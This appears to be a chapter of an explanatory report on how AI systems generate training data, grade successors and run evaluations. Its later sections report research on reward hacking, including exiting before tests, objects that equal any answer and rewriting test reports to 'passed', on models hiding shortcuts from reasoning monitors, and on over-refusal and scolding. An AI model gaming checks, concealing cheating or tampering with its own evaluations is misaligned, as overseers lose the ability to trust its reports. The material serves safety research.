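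This material is especially difficult to screen. No program can verify that an answer balances honesty and tact correctly, so the developer has to rely on people or another model to judge it against the principles. If that model interprets a principle wrongly, it may both write and approve examples that contain the error. A student model may also fail to follow a principle it can describe. After training on thousands of documents about honesty, it may describe honesty well and still hide a failed test when working as a programmer. Developers therefore have to test behavior in situations that look nothing like the training documents.

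### Learning from a stronger model

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. In its simplest form, the teacher answers questions and the student trains on the answers. Nvidia used three Chinese models as teachers for parts of Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning data: Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming.

The choice of teacher changed how many passes through the data were useful. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main teacher for an earlier model, performance largely stopped improving after one pass, but with Kimi K3 it kept improving over several. Nvidia suspects that a smaller model takes longer to learn Kimi's denser reasoning. Nvidia also discarded responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, to focus on well-developed reasoning. That rule removes any short, correct solution, so it may teach the student to write at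 length when it doesn't need to.

A student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from its text. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a developer with access to the teacher can train the student to match these probabilities. Nvidia did this for 1 trillion tokens with each of its two new models. For the smaller one, Lightning, it used the probabilities of the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position and grouped all other tokens together. Matching the teacher made up 90% of the training signal. The other 10% came from the actual next token in the text, so that the student still learned about rare tokens.

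Synthetic data also spreads between companies. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the model's 12.5-trillion-token pretraining collection came from datasets Nvidia released, which contain both real and synthetic text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose training repeated Nvidia's best-rated and synthetic web text several times. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on Nvidia's question-and-answer data, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote. An error that Qwen3 makes often can thus reach models whose developers never used Qwen3. Developers can find and remove the affected text later if they have a record of which model wrote each document.

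### Agents that plan and test the data

Agents can write training data much as they select it, revising what they produce after each training run. Wang and colleagues mention BenchEvolver, a system that turns existing coding problems into harder ones whose answers software can check. Its problems are used for both training and testing, which is efficient, but a student model may do well on the tests because it has learned the system's style of problem. Testing the student on independently written problems would reveal this.

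Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a more tightly controlled loop in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*. One agent chooses a research direction and another writes the program that carries it out. After the training run, a third agent analyzes the results without knowing what the first had predicted, which makes it less likely to read them as confirmation. A person then decides whether to adopt the final strategy, based on separate tests that the agents never see. The agents chose examples, designed rewards and ordered the material, but the same controls would suit agents that write data.

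In the mathematics task, agents chose training examples. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition, the resulting model solved 46.67% of the problems in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 33.33% after training on a random selection. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four more solved. The average success rate of a single attempt rose from 11.15% to 14.90%. Across four tests that the agents had not seen, the score with repeated attempts rose by 5.85 points. Later experiments sometimes improved the scores the agents could see without improving the hidden ones, so a loop that continues until the visible score stops rising may run too long.

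The software that gives a model tools and manages its work also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues changed only that software, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points. A developer who updates the software should therefore repeat the tests, even if the model is unchanged.

### Model collapse

If models learn from text written by earlier models, errors might build up until the text no longer resembles what people write. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this concern prominent with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality declined, a process they called model collapse. Rare content tends to disappear first, because a finite sample often contains too little of it for the next model to learn.

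A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. This method measures spread around the samples' own average, which always lies a little closer to them than the true average does. The new curve's variance, a measure of its spread, is therefore on average only 99/100 of the original's. If we keep drawing 100 samples from the latest curve and fitting another, the expected variance after 50 generations is 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the original.

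The tails shrink much more than the variance does. In the original curve, about 1 value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the center. If the center stays in place and the variance falls to 61%, fewer than 1 in 8,000 do. A typical chain also loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few chains stay wide and pull the average up. The median chain keeps only a little over a third of its variance after 50 generations. Larger samples slow this loss greatly. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance after 50 generations is still 99.5% of the original.

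Each generation in this example throws away all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep the original data and add to it. They analyzed linear regression, a method of fitting a straight-line relationship. The error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value when the data accumulated. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

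The bell curve behaves similarly. Suppose each generation adds 100 new samples to all the earlier ones and fits the next curve to the whole collection. Generation k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). This factor approaches 1 so quickly that the expected variance falls by less than 2% in total, however many generations follow.

| Generations | Expected variance, old data replaced | Expected variance, old data kept |
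|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.4% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 98.4% |

Current practice is closer to the right-hand column. Developers keep their old collections, and Nvidia's web snapshots go back to 2013, long before language models wrote much of the web. Rewriting and translation start from a real document, so each new text includes information that didn't come from the teacher. Filters remove some of the teacher's worst output. A major model therefore seems unlikely to collapse suddenly while developers continue to work this way.

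Synthetic data can still do harm even when the error is limited. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that, in some simple models, even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can leave an error that a larger training set does not remove. A dataset can also lose variety without a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. If one teacher model rewrites billions of pages under five instructions, much of the result may share a few structures and phrases. Average scores can stay high despite this loss, which is more likely to appear in tests on rare subjects, dialects and recent human writing, or in a direct comparison of the rewritten pages with their sources.

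### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text that appears to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, saying that it loved owls.
2. They asked this teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
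3. A program discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. This removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked this student about its favorite animal in many different ways.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training on the owl-loving teacher's numbers, and more than 60% of the time afterward. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and they included misaligned behavior as well as animal preferences.

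Effects in other models vary widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the rate at which a Qwen model named the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%, but got no effect for the dolphin. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied how a weakened safety behavior passes from teacher to student when the training data contains only harmless questions and answers. When the teacher's behavior had changed a great deal, students in one model family acquired between a quarter and a third of the change, and students in the other acquired up to 61%.

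### Why the starting model matters

Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student are copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount, *d*. On any input, the teacher's output changes by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each part of the output.

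The student then takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Its parameters change by approximately *s = aJᵀJd*, where *a* is a small positive number and *Jᵀ* is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. We can check whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction by multiplying the two changes together parameter by parameter and adding up the results. The total is *a|Jd|²*, which can't be negative because it is a positive number times a square.

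The student therefore moves toward the teacher's change or stays neutral, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from a training step that made it like owls, imitating its numbers cannot make the student worse at that objective. If the student starts from a different model, its table is different, so the product is no longer a square and may be negative. The result covers only one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a particular trait will show up in the student's answers.

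Experiments suggest that the numbers a teacher model generates carry accidental features of that particular model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) added random noise to a model's parameters and used the altered copy as both teacher and student. The change in the student's animal preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. Noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaningful associations, such as between cats and the number nine.

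*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' internal activity. A system prompt about an animal shifts the teacher's activity in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote, almost none of the preference passed to the student. They could also predict which preferences would transfer by adding the shift directly to the original model. For four animals, this had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences transferred.

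### When the effect disappears, and when it only seems to

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was moderate in size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA. Developers who train all of a large model's parameters may therefore face less risk than the early results suggested. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how its service trained the GPT models in the original experiments, so we can't tell from those results whether the effect depends on LoRA.

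The effect also depends on the system prompt. In the wolf experiment, the student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in training, but 12.9% without it. A test under a different prompt could therefore miss the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trait may still be there. The paper studied owl-loving models at the end of a chain of ten students, each trained on its predecessor's numbers. Without the usual system prompt, these models never mentioned owls in 180 replies. Yet on every question, their internal activity had shifted from the original model's toward the owl-loving teachers'. When the researchers added this shift to an untouched model, it began to mention owls.

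Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also give false reassurance. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training often makes related traits more likely, so a teacher that prefers emerald may shift the student toward a similar color. Hidden preferences can also pass without text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) detected a judge's preference passing through its scores alone in 17 of 48 settings.

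Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) discusses evidence that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover many subjects. The paper also tests a method that selects real examples by how well they agree with a trait, and its effects carried over to different student models. These findings are a concern for ordinary synthetic data, which is usually much more varied than lists of numbers.

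### What screening can and cannot find

Screening works best against faults that are visible in a single example, such as broken code, a wrong number, a missing passage in a translation or an openly harmful answer. It is much less reliable when the fault is a pattern spread across many examples. Hadley and Gultepe note that Cloud and colleagues had other models look for the hidden trait in the teachers' numbers, and the models did not find it. Filtering for forbidden words doesn't help if the words never appear. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

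Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that examines the whole dataset at once to find the system prompt that would best explain why a teacher wrote it. SALVE first finds a prompt made of numbers rather than words that helps the model predict the data, without changing the model itself. It then has the model put that prompt into words and keeps the sentences that help prediction most. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists, while seven other prompt-search methods never found it.

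SALVE's main tests involved simple preferences that the researchers had planted with a system prompt, so its success rate on complex traits that arise by accident is unknown. It also sometimes identified the teacher's trait in data that did not pass the trait to a student, so a positive result is a reason to investigate the data but does not show that the student has changed.

Hadley and Gultepe cite experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But paraphrasing replaces one model's wording with another's, and it can't be used as freely on code or proofs, where small changes may introduce errors.

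Inspection can miss a lot, so developers also need to train small models and compare them, as they would to test a data mixture. One model should train on the suspect data and the other on the same kind of data from a teacher without the suspected trait. Both should start from the same model as the intended student, and the tests should cover several system prompts and related traits, so that subliminal transfer has a chance to appear. A small model trained with LoRA may still behave differently from a large one trained in full, so developers have to repeat the behavioral tests on the finished successor.

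## Grading the next model during training

A training set shows a model examples of good answers, but reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so the grader strongly influences how the finished model behaves. In the early 2020s, developers usually based these scores on human judgments. Workers compared tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and a separate "preference model" learned to predict which answer people would choose. The preference model, itself an AI, then scored what the new model wrote during training.

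### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic replaced some of those human judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model to avoid harmful answers without asking anyone to label answers as harmful. They worked in six steps:

1. The researchers gathered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest.
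2. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, criticized its answer against a written principle and revised it. It repeated this four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. The researchers trained a pretrained model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. This new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A "feedback model" read both, along with a principle, and chose the better one.
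5. A preference model learned from these 182,831 AI verdicts on harmlessness and from 135,296 human verdicts on helpfulness.
6. The model from step 3 went through reinforcement learning, with the preference model supplying the scores.

People wrote the principles, a few worked examples and the helpfulness verdicts. The AI interpreted the principles in more than 180,000 particular cases. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the one trained this way less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained entirely on human feedback.

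The feedback model gave a probability for each answer, and training on these probabilities worked much better than training only on which answer it chose. When it reasoned step by step first, its probabilities moved near 0% or 100%, even for close calls. The researchers therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

Training for too long also made the model scold people, or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. A developer can catch this kind of fault early by counting repeated phrases during training.

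Developers have to compare an AI judge with the human graders it would replace, because those graders also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, and the resulting model often refused to discuss sensitive subjects.

### Rubrics, reasoning and automatic checks

A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" is little help in grading a medical explanation or a financial analysis. Developers now often use a rubric, a list of specific criteria for one kind of task or even a single question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to turn a rubric into a training score. Each criterion *j* has a weight *wⱼ*, and a judge sets *cⱼ* to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

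*r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ*

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct first treatment, 3 for a warning about drug interactions and 2 for plain language. An answer that omits only the warning scores 7/10. If it also recommends a useless supplement, it still scores 7/10, because no criterion covers that. The developer would have to notice the gap and add a criterion that subtracts points.

An agent that fails a long task 99 times in 100 learns little from a single pass-or-fail score at the end. A rubric can help by giving partial credit for the parts it got right. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use rubrics shaped by subject experts for this purpose in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

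The experts may not write every rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a system called QuRL that builds a separate rubric for each question from material on the web. People then choose the method and sources, but they may never read the criteria used to grade a particular answer.

Many judges also write out their reasoning before giving a score. This improved accuracy in Anthropic's 2022 tests, especially for larger models. Moonshot used similar judges to grade Kimi K2.5 on qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. The written reasoning helps an examiner find which criterion led to a strange score, but it can be wrong even when the result is good. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revised answers were generally less harmful.

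The automatic checks that screen synthetic mathematics and code can also score a model's answers during training, without a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that these checks need a correct answer to compare against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining such checks with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. A rubric can also deduct points from a mathematical solution that reaches the right number through a false step.

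Developers can also have a model write the task, a reference solution and the tests. The program that runs the tests applies them the same way every time, including any mistakes the model made in writing them. If the reference solution mishandles an empty list, the tests may reject correct programs and reward programs that share the error.

| Method | What people usually write | What the AI fills in | A fault that is easy to miss |
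|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | The principles and some example verdicts | The verdict in each case | A tone or stock phrase that scores well |
| Rubric | The aims and some or all of the criteria | Any remaining criteria, and whether an answer meets them | A serious error that no criterion covers |
| AI-written task with an automatic check | Instructions for writing tasks, and the software that runs them | The task, reference solution and tests | Tests that accept wrong work |

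A developer can check AI-written tests with little effort before training. An empty program, a program that exits immediately and a program with a deliberate error should all fail. A correct solution that a person wrote without seeing the reference solution should pass. Any task whose tests give the wrong result should stay out of the training set until someone has repaired it.

### Where AI judges go wrong

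Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published the best-known measurements of bias in AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). To test for order effects, they had one model answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs and favored whichever answer came first for 30%. An early Claude model favored the first answer for 75%.

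"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether AI graders favor longer answers by padding answers with reworded copies of points already made. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues found that answer length strongly affected scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. A GPT-4 model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

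Self-preference is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and the early Claude model gave its own answers one about 25 points higher, but they had too little data to be sure that this was bias.

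*Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates the two explanations more carefully. Its judges never score their own outputs, so the study can test whether they prefer other models from the same family, and it adjusts for the quality of the answers. It also records how predictable each answer is to the judge, because earlier research had linked self-preference to familiar text. Familiarity matters in training because a judge can favor the answer that sounds more like its own writing even when both answers come from the model being trained, as they usually do.

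The judges in the 2023 experiments are several generations old, so a developer should repeat the tests on any judge used today. The standard remedies each deal with a different bias:

- **Order:** Run each comparison in both orders, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Random ordering is cheaper and prevents a consistent advantage, but it leaves noise in the verdicts.
- **Length:** Compare answers of similar length, or adjust the score for length. A simple penalty on length can make the model leave out necessary detail.
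- **Authorship:** Hide which model wrote each answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows that labels attributing an answer to the judge or to another model can bias the verdict in either direction.
- **Family:** Use a judge from a different family, and have people grade a random sample without seeing its verdicts. Adding more judges helps less if they share the same errors.

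### What 10,000 biased comparisons teach

Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers that people consider equally good. One answer in each pair reads like the work of the judge's own model family, and the judge picks that answer 60% of the time. Over 10,000 comparisons, the judge picks the familiar style about 2,000 more times than the other.

More data will not fix this bias. An unbiased judge would pick the familiar style about 5,000 times, give or take about 100, so the extra 1,000 wins look like overwhelming evidence that the style is better. A preference model trained on these verdicts would learn to score the familiar style higher.

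The most common preference model, Bradley–Terry, expresses that advantage as the logarithm of the odds. Here it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, which is enough to outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose people prefer the unfamiliar answer 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.20 points. If the two effects add up, the judge will still pick the worse, familiar answer 55% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can turn this modest bias into a near-constant habit. Developers often include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength *β*. At the theoretical optimum, a reward advantage of *a* multiplies the odds of the favored style by *e^(a/β)*, which in this example is 1.5^(1/*β*). If the starting model used each style half the time, the result would be:

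| Penalty strength *β* | Answers in the judge's favored style |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the table shows where training is heading. It also shows why a partial remedy may not be enough. If the developer gives half of the comparisons to an unbiased judge, the familiar style's win rate falls to 55%, but with *β* at 0.1 the model would still use that style 88% of the time at the optimum. Running each comparison in both orders would not help, because this preference depends on style, not on the order of the answers.

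A small human check can reveal the problem before training. In 400 pairs that people consider equal, an unbiased judge should choose the familiar style about 200 times. The biased judge would choose it about 240 times, which is four standard deviations too many. This check works only for traits that someone has thought to test, so it could miss the kind of hidden preference that Kim and Choi studied.

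### How cheating pays, and how it can spread

A biased judge rewards the wrong style by mistake, but a model can also learn to exploit its grader, which is called reward hacking. The risk is greater when a model has written both the task and the test, because people may never have checked either for loopholes.

Penalties don't necessarily remove the incentive to cheat. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time and cheating succeeds 90% of the time. Success adds 1 point, and getting caught subtracts 2. If the monitor catches one cheat in three, cheating earns an average of 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23 points, less than the 0.4 for honest work. If it catches only one in five, cheating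 earns 0.5 points and training favors it.

The monitor's success rate can also fall during training. Undetected cheating scores higher than detected cheating, so training strengthens the methods that the monitor misses. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor only delays the problem. Separate safety training may not solve it either, since an agent that can tell when it is in safety training may learn to follow the rules only then.

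Models can also learn what graders tend to reward in general. Ong, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about several errors in preference models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others, including ones it had never been rewarded for exploiting. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model gave more weight to hints about reward, relative to direct instructions, as capabilities training continued.

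In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking to much broader misbehavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training program. After the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. For example, it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims.

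Preventing the cheating reduced this spread, as did inoculation prompting and more varied safety training. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to break rules. Clarke and colleagues' results on instructions that request reward hacking suggest also testing how the finished model behaves when it sees a similar instruction again.

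In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI tried to reproduce the result with open models. They gave the models difficult programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. A program could exit before the tests ran, create an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, or change the test report to "passed." In one version, the researchers described these tricks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings.

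The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. After one run, a seven-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65% of the time in a test called Frame Colleague, but no more than 5.5% of the time in any other test. A comparison model trained without the loopholes also became slightly more likely to misbehave, so the cheating may not explain the whole increase. Other attempts have produced frequent cheating with almost no wider misbehavior. Reward hacking can lead to wider misbehavior, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will, so a developer who finds it should test behavior well outside the original task.

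Golechha and colleagues also found that some models concealed the cheating when they wrote out their reasoning. When training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model could use a loophole while describing an honest attempt to solve the problem, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning because it can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final answer. This works best if the reasoning has no effect on the score. If a grader penalizes the model for discussing a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without discussing it.

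Google reported such a case in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the grader could see the model's reasoning. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

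At the start, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts it took. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, by the end it was taking 126 for every 100 at the start and mentioning about 80 of them, so the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46. On that assumption, a monitor that caught every mention in the reasoning would have shown a 10% drop in cheating when cheating had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from only one small run.

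Other developers have exposed the reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case at OpenAI in which AI graders could see several models' reasoning during training. It also reports that this happened at Anthropic in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Mythos. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no obvious effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well people could monitor the models stayed fairly constant.

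Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers this moderately strong evidence that the harm was small, but shows how a rare effect could have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of one model's attempts. If the model had revealed a harmful goal in 0.1% of those and received a lower score each time, only about 15 attempts in every million would have been affected. Over a very large training run, that might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, without necessarily changing either of OpenAI's measurements.

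This kind of fault can also pass to a successor. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model may learn to leave the same things out of its reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the same concern about using an affected model's reasoning to start training a later one.

OpenAI found its mistake with a program that scans training runs for graders that can see the reasoning. Running such a scan before and during training takes few resources compared with repeating the run. If the scan finds a problem, the developer also needs to trace which later models learned from the affected model's outputs.

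## Building, running and reading the tests

A faulty evaluation can lead a developer to release a model, or use it to build the next one, because of an incorrect score.

Evaluating an AI system involves writing test items, running the model on them, repairing the software when it breaks, scoring the transcripts (the records of what the model wrote and did) and summarizing the scores. AI systems now take part in all of this work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several methods, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

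### Writing the items

Models have written test questions since at least 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had a model write short questions about a trait, such as a wish for more power, and label the answer that would show it. Another model discarded items whose labels looked doubtful. The team produced 154 datasets with this and similar methods, and crowdworkers who checked the items agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The tests showed that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them, a behavior called sycophancy.

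Questions like these record what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it does when it has tools and a goal. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, therefore builds whole situations. A researcher describes one behavior, such as sabotaging a long task, and may add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and works out what would count as the behavior.
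2. It invents scenarios, each with a setting, a user and sometimes tools.
3. An agent plays the user and simulates the tools' replies, while the tested model responds.
4. An AI judge scores each transcript for the behavior, and a model summarizes the whole set.

To check Bloom, Anthropic instructed ten models to misbehave in particular ways. Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. For the tenth, people read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model misbehaved in the same way about as often. Anthropic's staff also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

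A rank correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that was three points too lenient on every transcript would still rank them perfectly, but it would report far too few bad ones. If a decision depends on how often a model misbehaves, the developer needs to compare the rate of misbehavior the judge finds with the rate people find.

Bloom writes new scenarios for each run, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. But two scores may differ because the scenarios differ. To compare a model with its successor, a developer should give both the same scenarios.

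Test writers, human or AI, also make mistakes in individual items. Anthropic notes that scores on many benchmarks level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, an airline's rules forbid changes to the cheapest tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules let a customer upgrade the ticket first and change it afterward, but the benchmark marked this solution as a failure. Someone had to read what the model did to find the problem, because the score showed only a failure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out the airline results because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet dealt with such loopholes.

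### Running the tests

A language model needs a harness to take a test that involves actions. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, returns the results and stops it when time runs out. The choice of harness can matter more than the difference between two models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on each task 15 times, and the model passed 65.4% of the attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex passed 57.5% in the same harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own, so Opus 4.6 led by 7.9 points when both models used the same harness and by 0.7 points when GPT-5.2-Codex used OpenAI's.

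Test settings also affect the score. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, about 10 points less than at maximum effort. An agent that prepares the runs chooses many such settings and can unintentionally bias the result. Weak settings are especially risky in tests for dangerous abilities because they make the model look less capable than it is. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, an experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. A developer can limit the problem by writing down the tools, effort and time limits before the first run, and by trying hard to get the model's best performance when the test is meant to rule out a danger.

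A harness can also fail to contain the model. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, so its actions could reach real systems.

### Models that repair their own tests

OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) that it used early versions of the coding model to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations. Engineers also used Codex to adapt the harness for the new model.

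Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) says some headlines overstated the case by announcing that Codex had built itself, because other software companies already used AI for similar work. The article is right about how independently the model worked, but even modest help can affect an evaluation if it comes at the right point. For example, when a model diagnoses a failed test, its diagnosis may determine whether people count the failure.

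Anthropic described a similar case the same month. It used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures it. It also warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

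Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believes its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. However, some of that evidence would have come from evaluations, so its absence would be less reassuring if a model had tampered with them.

Repairs can also inflate a score when the model has no hidden goal. Suppose a model correctly solves 700 of 1,000 problems, and bugs in the test software reverse 5% of the results. The software fails 35 correct solutions and passes 15 wrong ones, so the score is 68%. The model then investigates only the failures, as engineers often do, and repairs every bug it finds there. The 35 correct solutions now pass, but the 15 wrong ones still do too. Although every repair was correct, the score is now 71.5%, higher than the true 70%.

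In a test of safe behavior, those 15 unexamined passes might matter most. A developer can find them by examining passes as well as failures. The developer can also run an older model on the repaired software. If the older model's score has changed, part of the new model's gain may come from the repair.

### Reading the transcripts

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so other models do much of the reading. These models have the same biases toward length, order and familiar style as AI judges used in training. After the four internet incidents, Anthropic searched for others. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

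Finding the four known cases is a useful check, but a scan that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Planting several dozen artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the scan misses.

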